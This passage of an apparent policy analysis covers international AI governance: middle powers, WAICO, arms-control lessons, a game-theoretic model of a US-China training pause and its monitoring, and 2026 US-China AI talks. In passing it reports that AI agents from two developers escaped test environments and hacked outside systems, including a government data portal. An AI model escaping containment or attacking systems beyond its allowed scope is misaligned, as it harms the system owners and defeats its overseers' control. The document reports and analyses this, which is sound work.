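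Embedded evaluators could spot trouble earlier than an auditor who visits once a year. But Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to them voluntarily, so either company could end the arrangement when it became awkward. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would not need a company's invitation. Still, evaluators who work inside a company may come to see things as its staff do. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review led by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks.

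Employees often notice problems that auditors and regulators miss. Alexander Dyck and two other economists studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main federal regulator, 7%. An AI researcher who sees a dangerous test result is in a similar position to those employees, though it may be less obvious that the company has done anything wrong.

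California's frontier law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention private evaluators such as METR, so it may not protect a researcher who talks to one over their employer's objections. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list and require them to keep trade secrets confidential. OpenAI then couldn't fire an employee for warning METR about a dangerous model, though it could still fire one for passing its secrets to a competitor.

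## What influence can other countries have?

Other governments have much less power to influence AI companies than the United States does. Britain runs one of the best-known AI testing institutes, yet when it lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it could only ask for an exemption.

Middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea, India and the larger European states, are economically or technically strong but can't match the United States or China in AI. Most poorer countries have little compute, few specialists and hardly any say in the rules.

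### Who is missing from the rule-making?

In 2024, the UN counted about a hundred states that belonged to none of the seven main international AI initiatives. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) finds the same pattern in particular agreements for the "Global Majority", meaning countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania with a history of economic and racial marginalisation. By July 2025, 16 countries had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding treaty on AI, but none came from this group. Only four of the group (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) belong to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies with influential AI principles. Egypt is the only African country the paper names among the non-members that follow those principles.

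Countries outside Europe may sign the treaty, and five Latin American governments helped to negotiate it. But negotiating takes money and expert staff. In mid-2025, only about 13 of the African Union's 55 members had an AI strategy or a draft policy. In low-income countries, 27% of people have internet access, so governments there probably have more urgent digital problems than testing frontier models.

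*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that few states take part continuously in the most important AI talks. Companies and campaigners attend many of these talks, but governments set the agenda and negotiate the text. A country that sends no delegation therefore can't count on anyone else to object on its behalf.

Africa's absence from rule-making can affect what the rules cover. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists environmental harm, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies, as one of four main kinds of AI risk. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is mostly about safety and rights. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's members endorsed a declaration on AI that proposed a $60 billion fund. If fully raised, the fund would be only slightly larger than the amount OpenAI alone has committed to compute for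 2026.

### Building capacity at home

Japan has chosen to specialise in AI for robots and other machines. Its industrial technology agency selected Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, to develop the models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) considers this more promising than another national chatbot, because Japanese factories produce data that foreign developers can't easily get. Competing manufacturers can use federated training to contribute without showing one another their data. Each factory trains a copy of the shared model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model.

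China is ahead here too, since it installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore advises middle powers to focus on power grids, hospitals, railways and similar systems, where buyers may care more about who controls the technology than about its price.

Other programmes aim at general computing capacity, but the main limit of this strategy is their small scale. India had installed about 34,000 of a planned 100,000 publicly supported AI chips by mid-2026. Even if each installed chip matched an H100, together they would amount to about 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The EU has invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money. The total, about $35 billion, is less than OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. The first sites won't open until about mid-2028.

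These computers also depend on American suppliers. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so the US government could stop it from buying more. But Noetra could keep using the chips it already had. Anthropic's foreign customers, by contrast, lost Fable at once because it ran on someone else's computers.

In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) argue that a country doesn't need to make every part of its AI, but does need the authority to set rules for AI and enough compute, its own or shared with partners, to keep essential services running if a supplier withdraws. They compare this compute to a spare wheel.

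An open-weight model some months behind the best would be an adequate backup for a tax office, but much less useful to a cybersecurity agency whose attackers had the best model. The strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, so a country that switched to one might be replacing one dependence with another, though a milder one.

### Chokepoints in friendly hands

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, manufacturing and memory that American companies would need years to replace. According to García-Herrero and Dutta, the Dutch company ASML has more than 95% of the market for the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan's TSMC has about 70% of the market for contract chipmaking. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung lead the market for high-bandwidth memory.

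These countries have struggled to turn such positions into influence over AI. Farrell and Newman showed that a state can use a hub only if it has legal authority over that hub. The Dutch government has that authority over ASML, but the US government also claims some under its foreign direct product rules. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew the licence ASML needed to send one of its most advanced machines to China. So far, Dutch control over ASML has served American policy at least as much as any Dutch policy on AI.

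Taiwan relies on American support against a possible Chinese attack, so it could hardly threaten to withhold chips from American companies. García-Herrero and Dutta rate seven economies on their ability to produce AI and to govern it. Taiwan is a leader in chipmaking but gets the lowest of four grades on every measure of governance.

South Korea's chip industry depends on both China and the United States. More than half of the country's semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and Samsung and SK Hynix run factories there that need American equipment. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), the Korean government responded to the American export controls of 2022 and 2023 by negotiating waivers that let the two companies keep supplying those factories, and it avoided a final choice between the two powers. Tran calls this "delay and hedging" and compares it to insurance, because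 a country that waits can see which technologies and alliances last before it makes investments it can't undo.

The waivers gave Korean companies time to move their investments, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers. Waivers that another government can withdraw are a small benefit to get from controlling a product that Nvidia can't do without.

Brookings advises middle powers not to use these supplies as weapons, because threats would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It hopes that mutual dependence will restrain everyone. The June 2026 order is evidence against this, at least for sudden decisions. The order cut off Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese users along with everyone else, and there is no public sign that American officials considered what those countries supply.

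### How European rules spread

The EU's strongest asset is its market. EU rules spread abroad without a treaty, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". A global company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a separate product for each market, so a European law can change what people in Kenya or Canada buy.

An AI rule's effect abroad depends on what it requires. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries. If the EU makes it test that model for dangerous abilities or protect it from theft, people everywhere benefit. If the EU requires a label or a filter, the developer can add it only for European users. The developer can also release a product late in Europe or not at all, and then the rule may change nothing elsewhere.

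European rules also spread when other legislatures copy them. Bills in Brazil, Chile and Mexico sort AI systems by risk, as the AI Act does. Okolo and Raji cite critics who doubt that such laws suit countries with different social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement. A regulator with few staff may be able to check local start-ups but not a foreign developer, so a copied law could hold back the local companies it was supposed to help.

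The European Commission may soon test how far its powers extend. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

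Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research prevents the Commission from regulating such tests. If they are right, European law would mostly apply once a company offers a model to customers, and would not cover incidents during testing, like the attack on Hugging Face. If the Commission wins, it could regulate experiments inside American laboratories more closely than any US federal law on frontier AI now does.

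García-Herrero and Dutta conclude from the loss of Fable that law without compute is weak, since none of the EU's rules could keep the model available. That is a little unfair to the AI Act, which was never meant to guarantee supply. Still, the episode shows that the EU's leverage over companies that want to sell in Europe is no help when a company's own government forbids the sale.

### Pooling what each country does best

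García-Herrero and Dutta propose that middle powers combine their strengths, an approach they call coordinated specialisation. Their ratings suggest why this might work. The EU leads on five of seven measures of governance but gets one of the two lowest grades on nine of the eleven layers of AI production, while Taiwan's ratings are nearly the reverse. In the proposed coalition, Europe would contribute law and chipmaking tools, Taiwan would contribute chips, and South Korea would contribute memory. Japan would add rules for sharing data across borders, and India its experience of building digital services for a huge population.

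Their model is Airbus, which competed with Boeing because France, Britain, Germany and Spain built different parts of the same aircraft. They concede that it is an unusually successful example. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud-computing project that spent years on standards and pilot projects but never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Unlike Airbus, Gaia-X had no customers with binding orders and no single company responsible for delivery.

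The two papers disagree about where to begin. García-Herrero and Dutta want an international agreement on data, audits and shared benefits before anyone builds anything, because otherwise a country that relies on a partner's compute has only replaced one dependence with another. Brookings would start with a few governments and companies paying for a first project around Noetra, and admit others later. The history of Gaia-X supports the Brookings approach, because years of discussion about rules did not lead to a product. A small first project would also show early whether governments were willing to pay.

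Brookings thinks the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions. It hopes public purchasing can fill part of the gap. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction a year, so 1% of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. But much of this spending goes on things like roads and medicines, and governments would have to accept that the coalition's AI might be worse or more expensive than what they can buy now.

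Keeping the members together is also difficult. García-Herrero and Dutta admit that a country with enough compute of its own would be tempted to stop sharing it, and they don't offer a solution. Brookings proposes giving access only to members that keep contributing. That should work for compute, which the other members can withhold, but not for bargaining power. If the coalition made OpenAI adopt a safer design worldwide, a country that had left would benefit as much as a member.

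The United States may also object. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative with 24 signatories to secure AI supplies, from minerals to models. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would bar countries from combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's new AI organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a club of middle powers. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

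### Countries as brokers

Tran argues that a neutral country may be useful to two rival powers because AI is opaque. Even developers can't fully explain how their models reach an answer, and the rivals can't check each other's claims, so they may come to depend on audits and certificates from a third party both trust.

Singapore is Tran's best candidate for a broker. It works with the United States, China and the EU on separate subjects without aligning itself fully with any of them, and it has published a framework for managing AI risks since 2019. Because its strengths are in data, standards and digital services, it can change partners more easily than South Korea, which has enormous chip factories. Industry groups have adopted the framework as a template, but Tran gives no case in which the United States or China accepted Singapore's assurances about the other's models, so its role as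 a broker remains only a possibility for now.

India tries to influence what AI talks focus on. When it hosted the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI away from security and precaution and towards development and inclusion. Tran finds similar language in later negotiations. India influenced the wording, but Tran doesn't claim to have shown that this changed what any government or company did.

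### The forums open to weaker states

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted in August, set up two of the four main forums, a scientific panel modelled loosely on the UN's climate panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance. The other two are the series of AI summits that Britain began in 2023 and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026.

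| | Members | How it decides | Powers | Who sets the agenda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, no more than two from one country | The experts agree on a report | Assesses evidence but doesn't prescribe policy | The experts, within limits set by the General Assembly |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states; companies and campaigners can attend | Discussion, which the chairs summarise | None over states or companies | Two chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
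| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Each government chooses whether to sign | Voluntary pledges | The host |
| WAICO | 38 founding states; open to any state | No voting rules in the plans before its founding | Shares technology and training, runs joint projects | Mainly China so far |

The UN forums give poorer countries the most equal standing. The United States and China can have at most two experts each on the panel, and any government can speak in the Dialogue. But the leading powers can ignore both bodies with few consequences.

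A summit host has more control, since it chooses the guests and the theme. Britain, South Korea and France held the first three summits, and India held the fourth in February 2026. *The AI Governance Void* (2026), an account of the Indian summit by the campaign group Global Partners Digital, argues that the programme covered almost every AI topic, so nobody could build a coalition around any one of them. The group also thought India was too friendly to technology companies because it wanted their investment. A host that needs the companies' money may find it hard to press them, even on a subject it chose. Even a host with a clear aim can't make anyone sign. In 2025 the United States and Britain refused to endorse the declaration from France's summit.

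Of the four, only WAICO is an organisation of member states with its own treaty. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared WAICO's proposed design with those of 14 other international agreements and bodies on AI. Western-led bodies tend to admit countries that share certain values, while UN bodies are open to all but refer to human rights. WAICO is open to every state, does not require members to share particular values and puts development first. Of the other 14, only a 2023 declaration by China combined these features.

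They also scored each body's priorities by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN bodies 0 and the EU's AI Act −2. The scale is skewed towards positive scores, because a body that stressed all five equally would score +1. It also treats safety as the opposite of development, although a country could reasonably want both. The comparison of entry rules is more convincing.

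Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Eight more had signed by the end of the month, including Vietnam, Tanzania, Iran and Sudan, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (2026). No EU country was a member when China invited the European Commission to join in October, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az. In November China's ambassador in Washington also invited the United States.

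China has a great deal of influence over what WAICO does because it proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters in Shanghai and keeps the treaty documents. Other members can make suggestions. At the first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said that some other members liked the idea, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. It is unclear whether other members can outvote China on anything that matters to it. Guey and colleagues found in June that nobody had yet settled who would pay for WAICO or make its decisions.

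Poorer countries may gain most from the rivalry between the two clubs, WAICO and Pax Silica. Kazakhstan has joined both, and each leading power has a reason to offer such a country better terms than the other does. They can offer mostly technology, training and investment. Neither club gives Kazakhstan any say over how fast American or Chinese developers build more powerful models.

### Everyone first, or the leaders first?

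At the conference where China announced WAICO's founding, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The moral case for giving other countries a say is simple, since an AI catastrophe would harm people whose governments had no part in causing it.

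There are also practical reasons to involve other countries. Before November 2026, Chinese companies rented much of their foreign compute in Malaysia. If the United States and China agreed to limit training only on their own territory, developers could move some of it to countries that hadn't signed. Governments also know their own conditions best. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) reports on a study of 327 documents from the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the G20 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. The study found that these groups pursue similar aims, such as preventing bias, by different means. For example, African governments want more representative data, while Southeast Asian governments favour safeguards in the algorithms.

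That study is weaker evidence for inclusion than its title suggests. Official documents show what governments intend, but can't show whether the different methods work equally well. The United States and China also belong to the G20 and APEC, so half of the forums don't show other countries acting without them.

The opposing view is that the leading powers must agree first, because nobody else can slow the race. The United States and China have received about 82% of the AI compute supplied since 2022. A treaty on the largest training runs would cover nearly every frontier developer if only those two signed it, but would restrain almost nobody if 150 other countries signed without them. Wider talks also give more governments a chance to delay or weaken the text. Guey and colleagues gave each body up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership,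 and their scores offer some support for this view. The nine bodies with narrower membership average 3.1 points, and the six with broader membership average 2. But some narrow bodies score very low, so limiting membership doesn't by itself make a body strong.

Each view is more persuasive about a different kind of rule. For AI in hiring, policing or health care, a deal between the United States and China would do little for a patient in Nairobi, and local governments would still have to write and enforce the rules. For limits on frontier training, the United States and China have to be among the first to agree. They would probably also need the support of countries with large data centres for rent, and of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which could refuse to supply anyone who broke the limits. Even with all these countries, the group would be much smaller than the UN.

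The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how other countries might fare if the leading AI powers agreed on terms first. Countries without nuclear weapons got to bargain over the treaty's text only after the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967. They won some changes, including a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. In return, they accepted a precise duty not to build nuclear weapons, with inspections. The disarmament promise had no deadline, and many of them complain that the nuclear powers have never kept it.

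## Can unequal rivals agree on limits and keep to them?

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build any, and most have kept that promise for decades, although the treaty lets five other countries keep their nuclear weapons. Countries of very different strength can therefore agree to limit a dangerous technology. The United States and China would find a limit on AI harder to keep, because a training run is easier to hide than a uranium plant and a secret advance might bring an advantage within months.

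### What earlier bargains offered the weaker side

The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed partly because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should act first. The plan would have put every dangerous stage of atomic production under an international authority, but let the United States keep its bombs until that authority was working. The Soviet government wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and accept inspections afterwards. The American plan would have required Soviet scientists to stop work when American scientists already knew how to build a bomb. The follower in the earlier invented game has the same problem if it must dismantle its project before the leader pays.

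Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and the members promised to share it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts material to bombs. They aim to notice within a month if a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium goes missing, and within three months if the material is still in spent reactor fuel. Those times are roughly how long a country would need to make a weapon from each. Inspectors have sometimes failed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and they uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War, because until then they had checked only the material Iraq declared.

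The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave poorer countries more time to comply and money to help them do it. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996, while developing countries that used little of them had until 2010. In 1990 the members set up a fund, financed by the rich countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards. Members also had to restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members, which made staying out expensive.

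Some of this would work for AI. A country that refused to sign could lose access to advanced chips, if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea took part. The two sides could also exchange small concessions, so that neither had to make its biggest one first.

Giving lagging countries later deadlines is riskier for AI than it was for CFCs, because a country that could train frontier models for another ten years might end up ahead of everyone. Using CFCs in refrigerators for another ten years gave a country no power over its neighbours. A common cap on capability would be a safer way to give the lagging country extra time.

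The Montreal Protocol was also easier to check than limits on AI training would be. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again, and air measurements later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Outsiders can measure little from an AI training run except the heat it produces.

### When inspection is itself a danger

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that checking an agreement can be as dangerous as having none, because inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a country is complying, and what they see may help its rival attack it. If no form of inspection is revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two will keep arming even though both would prefer a limit.

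One of their cases is Iraq in the 1990s. The organisations that guarded Saddam Hussein also helped to hide his weapons programmes, so UN inspectors needed to investigate them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those organisations. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even where it had no weapons to hide.

The problem is less severe when rivals can count each other's weapons from a distance. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, and they agreed to limit both.

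AI inspections would expose the United States and China to different dangers. A foreign inspector who reads an American developer's training code to check that it isn't building a more capable model could also copy its methods. China has fewer methods to lose, but a full list of its data centres would help the American government if it were planning sabotage. Inspectors who counted chips instead of reading code would learn much less about a developer's methods, but they would also have weaker evidence of compliance.

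### Why one country can't pause for long

In Gan's earlier model, which had no foreign rivals, a common rule for American companies cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a follower country that starts six months behind and keeps racing. If the leader's companies kept to that rule's slow pace, the follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. With safety research held at 5% of compute, the leader's best steady pace uses 2.5% of compute for capability research instead of 0.06%. The risk is then 57%, more than half of it from the follower.

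Some domestic rules increase the total risk. Gan tests a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows the leader mostly near the end, when its models are most capable. The ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own models from 75% to 65%, but it lets the follower catch up, so two countries have very dangerous models at once. The total risk rises to 97%, compared with 80% if both simply race.

The leader is only six months ahead, but it can still stop completely for about a year without losing its lead. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods and knowledge. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks.

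Suppose that diffusion accounts for 80% of the follower's progress when the leader stops. When the gap has halved, so has diffusion, and the follower progresses at 60% of its original speed. Near the end, it relies almost entirely on its own research and its speed falls to about 20%, so it takes about 12 months to close a six-month gap. Nobody has measured the 80%; Gan calculated it from the six- and 12-month figures in the AI Futures Project's policy proposals.

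### What a mutual pause would need

If both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, neither gains on the other. In Gan's model, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the total risk from 80% to 7%. This assumes that all danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because its AI can then stop the second country's. If the second country's AI remains dangerous until its own takeoff is complete, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

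The follower could also cheat by restarting its research in secret. The leader's response window is the time the follower then needs to catch up. This window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating after two years has sixteen times as much compute as when the pause began. It catches up in 5.74 months, even though neither country's best model changed during the pause.

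Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent this. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If one advances undetected while the other holds back, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both race. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own research and the cheater gets 1. When the chance of being caught in time is 32%, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying.

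A shorter window requires more monitoring to reach that 32%. Both countries will accept the monitoring only if it lowers each one's payoff by less than 1.5, the difference between cooperating and racing.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | What is left of the gain of 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
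| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, when the follower would need 6.89 months to catch up. After that, monitoring could still prevent cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until at least month 31.8. The calculation stops there because a follower that began cheating any later would not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended and the leader restarted. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. If the leader needed two months to restart its research after discovering a violation, cooperation would last only until month 10.9.

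An agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. Without this requirement, Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. In the simulations, if the follower matches the leader's research, the risk that remains after a 36-month pause falls by 32%. A cut of that size raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5, but the extra time disappears if checking the safety research makes monitoring 27% more expensive.

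A more drastic term would be for both countries to stop adding chips. In Gan's equations, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so this would keep it at 12 months or more. A freeze would be much harder to agree on, since the same chips serve paying customers.

### Why more equal rivals have less time

Aschenbrenner expected a treaty between evenly matched rivals to be unstable, and Gan's model supports this. In one case, the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. That research doesn't slow down as the gap closes, so the follower catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Preventing it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin a pause.

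If the two countries are exactly level, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead brings little advantage. If a country needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if six months' progress is enough, cooperation can't start.

Inequality in the control each country expects from a race has the opposite effect. In the main example, each expects half of the control over AI if both race. If the leader expects 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, so cooperation ends at month 10.8. Agreement is therefore easiest when the follower is clearly behind in compute but can still expect a fair share of influence.

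### How far to trust the dates

The window shrinks because compute grows, and Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint between companies depends on how soon each can see the other's progress. But the exact months depend on numbers Gan chose. The values of survival and control that produce the 2.5 and the 3.2 are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

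The game also uses lower risks than the rest of the model. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement lasts only from then until month 10.4.

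The model may exaggerate what the follower gains by cheating, because it counts passing the leader's frozen AI models as a decisive victory. Yet even a leader that waited the full 36 months would complete its takeoff first in the model, because it does research much faster, so a follower that cared only about finishing first would have no reason to cheat.

Other assumptions understate the cost of monitoring. A 32% chance of detection removes the average profit from cheating, but a follower that tries anyway succeeds 68% of the time. A government would probably want better odds. By Gan's formulas, cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times the whole gain from cooperating.

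Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. If inspections leaked enough of the leader's methods to speed up diffusion by 10%, the follower's catch-up time would fall by about 0.6 months.

### Counting chips and checking training runs

Gan tests the kind of agreement that the AI Futures Project proposes in its "Plan A". Under that plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race and would pause from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters.

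Governments can already do part of this from outside, using satellite images and sales records as Epoch AI does. The main weakness is undeclared chips. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the time.

Inspectors inside a declared data centre could count its chips and read their serial numbers. They could later check whether anyone had moved a chip by measuring how quickly it responds to a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that responds within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly close to the server. This method is probably one of the nearest to being ready, because it mostly needs secure software and a network of servers. It can't locate a disconnected chip.

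Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would use it to rerun parts of the training on a computer they trusted and check whether they got the same snapshot. There is no public sign that two rival governments have tried this on a frontier model. The rerun also requires someone to handle the developer's code and data, so both sides would have to trust the people and machines involved.

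A cheat could also use only a small part of its compute to avoid attention. In Gan's model, a quarter of the compute gives half the research speed. By the simple version of the catch-up formula, a secret programme of that size would need about 16 months to catch up, compared with 12 at full size, because most of the catching up comes from diffusion. The 16-month estimate is probably too low, since copying a rival's methods also takes compute. Still, finding the largest data centres would not be enough to rule out cheating.

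An American assessment of the START nuclear treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation matters and having time to respond. For AI, governments have made the most progress on collecting information, but only about large sites.

### Paying for restraint

Even a small payment from the leader could make an agreement last longer. When the leader expects 55% of the control, cooperation ends at month 10.8. If the leader promises the follower 0.2 at the end of the pause, provided both have complied, cooperation lasts until month 18.9 again by Gan's formulas. The payment reduces what the leader gets from cooperating by about 7%.

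Chips would be a poor thing to offer the follower in return for agreeing to limits, though they are what the United States has most often used in bargaining. They would give the follower more compute to cheat with, which would shorten the response window that the agreement depends on.

The leader could avoid this problem by offering access to models that run on its own servers. But it can withdraw that access within hours, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026, so China would be unwise to give up anything permanent in return. Shared safety research is harder to take back and reduces the danger to both sides, although some of it would also strengthen the follower's models.

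In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for a US promise of regular fuel oil deliveries and an international project to build two modern power reactors. The freeze held for about eight years. But deliveries were often late, the reactors were never finished, and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. The deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

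Smaller exchanges would limit what either side could lose if the other stopped cooperating. For example, China might open one large data centre to inspectors in return for a year of access to an American model that finds software flaws. Governments would also learn whether inspections worked before relying on them for a pause.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Their governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they did not agree to limit its development.

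The US and China held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden, and resumed talks in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the new talks. China's commerce ministry, quoted by the Chinese news site ifeng, called them the countries' first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the negotiators discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

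At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither side had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what the two would tell each other.

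Those details will largely determine whether the channel is useful. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the next round would have to settle, including how to define a serious risk, how quickly to report an incident, and what happens if a country doesn't report one. It quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying the two sides had left specifics until November because they were short of time.

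A working channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked several websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warns that if agents like these broke into sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. A channel would let the two governments ask each other about such incidents, though neither would have to believe the answer. It would also be useful during a pause, because real inspectors would raise some false alarms about cheating, whereas every alarm in Gan's model is true.

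In a speech on 10 November, Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange is more modest than a joint standard, but it could make one easier to write. In a Caixin column later that month, Gilad Abiri proposed that the next subject be what developers must do before releasing a system.

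At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi reached an understanding about military AI that, according to VOA, is in no written statement. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The official Chinese account says only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, and does not mention any limit on military systems.

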